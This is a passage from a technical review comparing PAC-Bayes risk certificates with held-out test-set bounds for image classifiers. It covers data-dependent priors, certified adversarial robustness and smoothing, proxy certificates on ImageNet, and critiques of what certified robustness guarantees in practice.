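PAC-Bayes gives a slightly looser bound than a held-out test set even when the posterior equals the prior, so that the KL term is zero and the images in the bound act as a test set. For 3,000 failures in 10,000 trials, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is then 32.1%, compared with 31.1% for the binomial test-set bound. About two thirds of the difference comes from the term $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, and *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) lists its removal as an open question. Without this term, the bound would be 31.4%, which is the Chernoff bound, a common approximation to the binomial bound. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the standard PAC-Bayes proof can be tighter than the Chernoff bound. In their experiments on artificial one-dimensional tasks with 30 to 60 examples, PAC-Bayes could compete with the Chernoff bound but not with the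 binomial bound, even though they optimised both the prior and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues got a more favourable result in their 2021 study of self-certified learning, which uses the same data to train and certify a network. They took four datasets with 3,751 to 11,183 examples and removed up to 98% of each at random. The PAC-Bayes certificate had a clear advantage only once they had removed at least 75%. With 98% removed, 92 examples remained in Spambase, a spam-detection dataset, and 75 in Bioresponse, a dataset on the biological effects of molecules. The test-set bounds for these two were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes bounds stayed below 20% for Spambase and below 50% for Bioresponse.

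Part of this advantage comes from how they split the data. They reserved 10% for testing, or nine of the 92 examples. Even if a network makes no mistakes on nine examples, the binomial upper limit on its error rate is 31% at their confidence level. Their PAC-Bayes certificates used between 20% and 50% of the data. A test set of 46 examples with no mistakes would lower the limit to 7%, though it would leave fewer examples for training. However, they report similar results with a 20% test set. It seems reasonable to conclude that self-certification helps when data are very scarce, but the benefit is probably smaller than these experiments suggest.

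On larger datasets, a held-out test set usually gives a lower limit on the risk than a PAC-Bayes certificate does. Picard-Weibel and colleagues reanalysed 14 certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had published for networks with data-dependent priors. For each, they calculated the limit that a developer would get by stopping after the prior and using the remaining images as a test set. This limit was lower than the certificate in 13 of the 14 cases. For a 13-layer CIFAR-10 network whose prior used half the data, the test-set limit was 19.7% and the certificate was 21.3%. For a nine-layer network whose prior used 70% of the data, the figures were 22.5% and 23.8%.

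These figures support García-Pérez and colleagues' objection that the method becomes a train-test split. They observe that the CIFAR-10 posteriors in this line of work hardly differ from their priors and are no more accurate. Without data-dependent priors, all the learning has to happen in the posterior. In their smallest network, with 9,946 weights, the error fell from about 91% under the random prior to at most 59% on the training images, but the certified upper bound on the error was 74%.

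### Why the prior matters so much

Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on the distribution of training error among networks drawn from the prior. Two priors with the same error distribution therefore give the same best guarantee, whatever the architecture or number of weights.

This may explain why a larger network need not have a larger KL term. The KL term measures how much probability has to move from bad networks to good ones, and a larger network with a well-trained prior may need less movement. Mustafa and colleagues found a similar gap for networks with 4.8 million and 41 million weights, which fits this explanation. However, the theorem concerns the best posterior of any shape, while the experiments use Gaussians.

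A good guarantee therefore requires a prior that already gives some weight to good networks. A guarantee of 1.5% error from 60,000 examples with Catoni's bound requires a prior probability of at least $5.3\times10^{-12}$ on networks with a training error below 1.65%. Even this small probability is hard to reach with a prior that uses no data. For example, a prior that could already sort MNIST digits perfectly into 20 groups, and only had to guess each group's label, would reach this error with a probability of about $2\times10^{-20}$.

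The theorem applies to any nonnegative loss, including the adversarial loss. A robust certificate therefore needs a prior that contains enough robust networks. Random weights evidently did not provide them on CIFAR-10, where the posterior did no better than guessing.

PAC-Bayes can still improve a great deal on its prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with 500 training examples and two classifiers, one that makes no mistakes on them and one that is wrong half the time. A prior that weights both equally has an average error of 25%, but the PAC-Bayes bound on the best posterior's error is 6.2%.

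### The data-split objection to robust certificates

Mustafa and colleagues trained the prior on 35,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the other 15,000 both to train the posterior and to compute the bound. The objection is that a developer could stop after training the prior, smooth the network at the prior's centre and test it on the 15,000 images. If the smoothed network failed on 30% of them, its adversarial risk would be at most 31.0% with 99% confidence.

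The remaining images can still be used to train the posterior, whereas test images can't be used for training, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge. The benefit depends on how much the network learns from these extra images. With a KL term of 500, a PAC-Bayes certificate of 31.0% would require the posterior's certified error to be about 19%, even with unlimited sampling of weights. With 300 weight vectors, it would have to be about 12%. The second stage of training would therefore need to lower the certified error by at least 11 percentage points to match the test-set bound.

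Mustafa and colleagues do not report the certified error of the prior's central network on the 15,000 images, so the actual improvement is unknown. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the comparable gain was 0.15 points. A gain of 11 points seems unlikely, although adversarial training leaves more room for improvement.

Mustafa and colleagues' method withholds 15,000 images from the training of the prior, which provides most of the model's robustness. That is more than the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. So although they say the method removes the need for a separate test set, it does not leave more images for training the prior.

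### Where the percentage points go

The table compares both kinds of certificate for a recorded failure rate of 30%. The PAC-Bayes certificate uses the settings of Mustafa and colleagues with the corrected divisor and an assumed KL term of 500, and holds with 97% confidence. The test-set certificate uses 10,000 images and holds with about 99% confidence.

| Contribution | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set certificate |
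|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| False certificates from noise draws | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Finite sample of weight vectors | +9.0 | none |
| Finite sample of images | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| KL term | +11.2 | none |
| Total | 52.1% | 31.2% |

Drawing new weight vectors for every image would remove the 9 points added for sampling weights and lower the PAC-Bayes total to about 43%. The KL term adds 11 points because the posterior is trained on the same images.

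Pointwise looseness is part of the recorded 30% in both columns, so a test set does nothing about a weak certifier.

Noise also makes the classifier less accurate. This raises the true adversarial risk, so it does not appear in the table as looseness, but it matters when a better classifier is available. The PAC-Bayes method adds noise to both the weights and the inputs. A smoothed network with fixed weights needs only the input noise, and a Lipschitz-bounded network needs neither. A developer can use a test set to certify any of these classifiers, and can therefore choose the most robust one.

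### Proxy certificates

Smoothing is expensive again once the network is in use, because every new input needs thousands of noise draws. The proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* avoid most of them. The method needs 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images that the network did not train on, and works as follows:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on every calibration image.
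2. Add noise to each image once and record the score that the network gives to the predicted label.
3. Find the lowest score threshold at which the test would rarely approve an image that the full certificate rejected.
4. For a new input, choose the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, then approve it if the score on one more noisy copy exceeds the threshold.

To keep the rate of false approvals (accepted inputs whose label a perturbation has changed) below $\alpha$ under attack, the calibration must meet a stricter limit on clean images, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - r/\sigma)$. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this limit is 2.7% at radius $r = 0.14$ and 0.4% at $r = 0.5$. At $r = 0.75$ it is 0.08%, which 500 images are too few to verify, so the basic method cannot approve anything at that radius.

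On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of inputs with 2,000 forward passes each. The proxy approved 56% with 51 passes each, and its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejected an input raised the approved share to 72%, with an average of 829 passes. At a radius of 0.5, full smoothing certified 55% of inputs and the proxy approved 29%.

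The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over inputs, noise and calibration sets, so the rate can be higher for a particular class or an unlucky calibration set. It also does not cover whether the original prediction was correct. An approved answer can be wrong only if the network already mislabels the clean image or if a perturbation changes the label, so the probability of an approved wrong answer is at most the clean error plus $\alpha$. This is useful for a system that can refuse to answer, but it does not bound the adversarial risk, because an attacker may still cause many refusals.

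### What a certificate means in use

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A pointwise certificate gives a distance within which the predicted label cannot change. It does not establish that the label is right or that the input is unaltered, and even an adversarial example can have a certificate. Their example is a classifier that predicts the same label for every input, with a fixed probability of 0.75. Every prediction gets a certificate, but most are wrong.

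They also warn that an attacker who can see the certified radii learns where to search for adversarial examples, and recommend showing the radii only to trusted users. Rotations and other geometric changes usually fall outside the certified set. They worry most about "security theater", in which organisations neglect other protections because of the word "guarantee".

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that any certified improvement makes a model more secure, even if the protection is incomplete, but they think false confidence is likely to outweigh this benefit. They also consider the objection that certificates are currently meant for technical users, who know the limits of certification. Their answer is that other people will rely on these systems too, and may misread what a certificate guarantees. Both answers are predictions about human behavior, and the paper includes no measurements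 of how users respond to certificates.

The objection about wrong labels is much weaker against a risk certificate, because the certificate counts mistakes on labelled examples. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label would have a certified error of 90%. The objections about other kinds of attack apply fully to both a PAC-Bayes bound and a test set. Both also assume that new images come from the same distribution as the images used to compute them.

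A risk certificate also bounds only an average over images the attacker does not choose. If the adversarial risk is 30%, an attacker who can try ten random images has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least one. Whether a certificate of 31% is reassuring depends on how many attempts the system allows and how much harm a single success would do.
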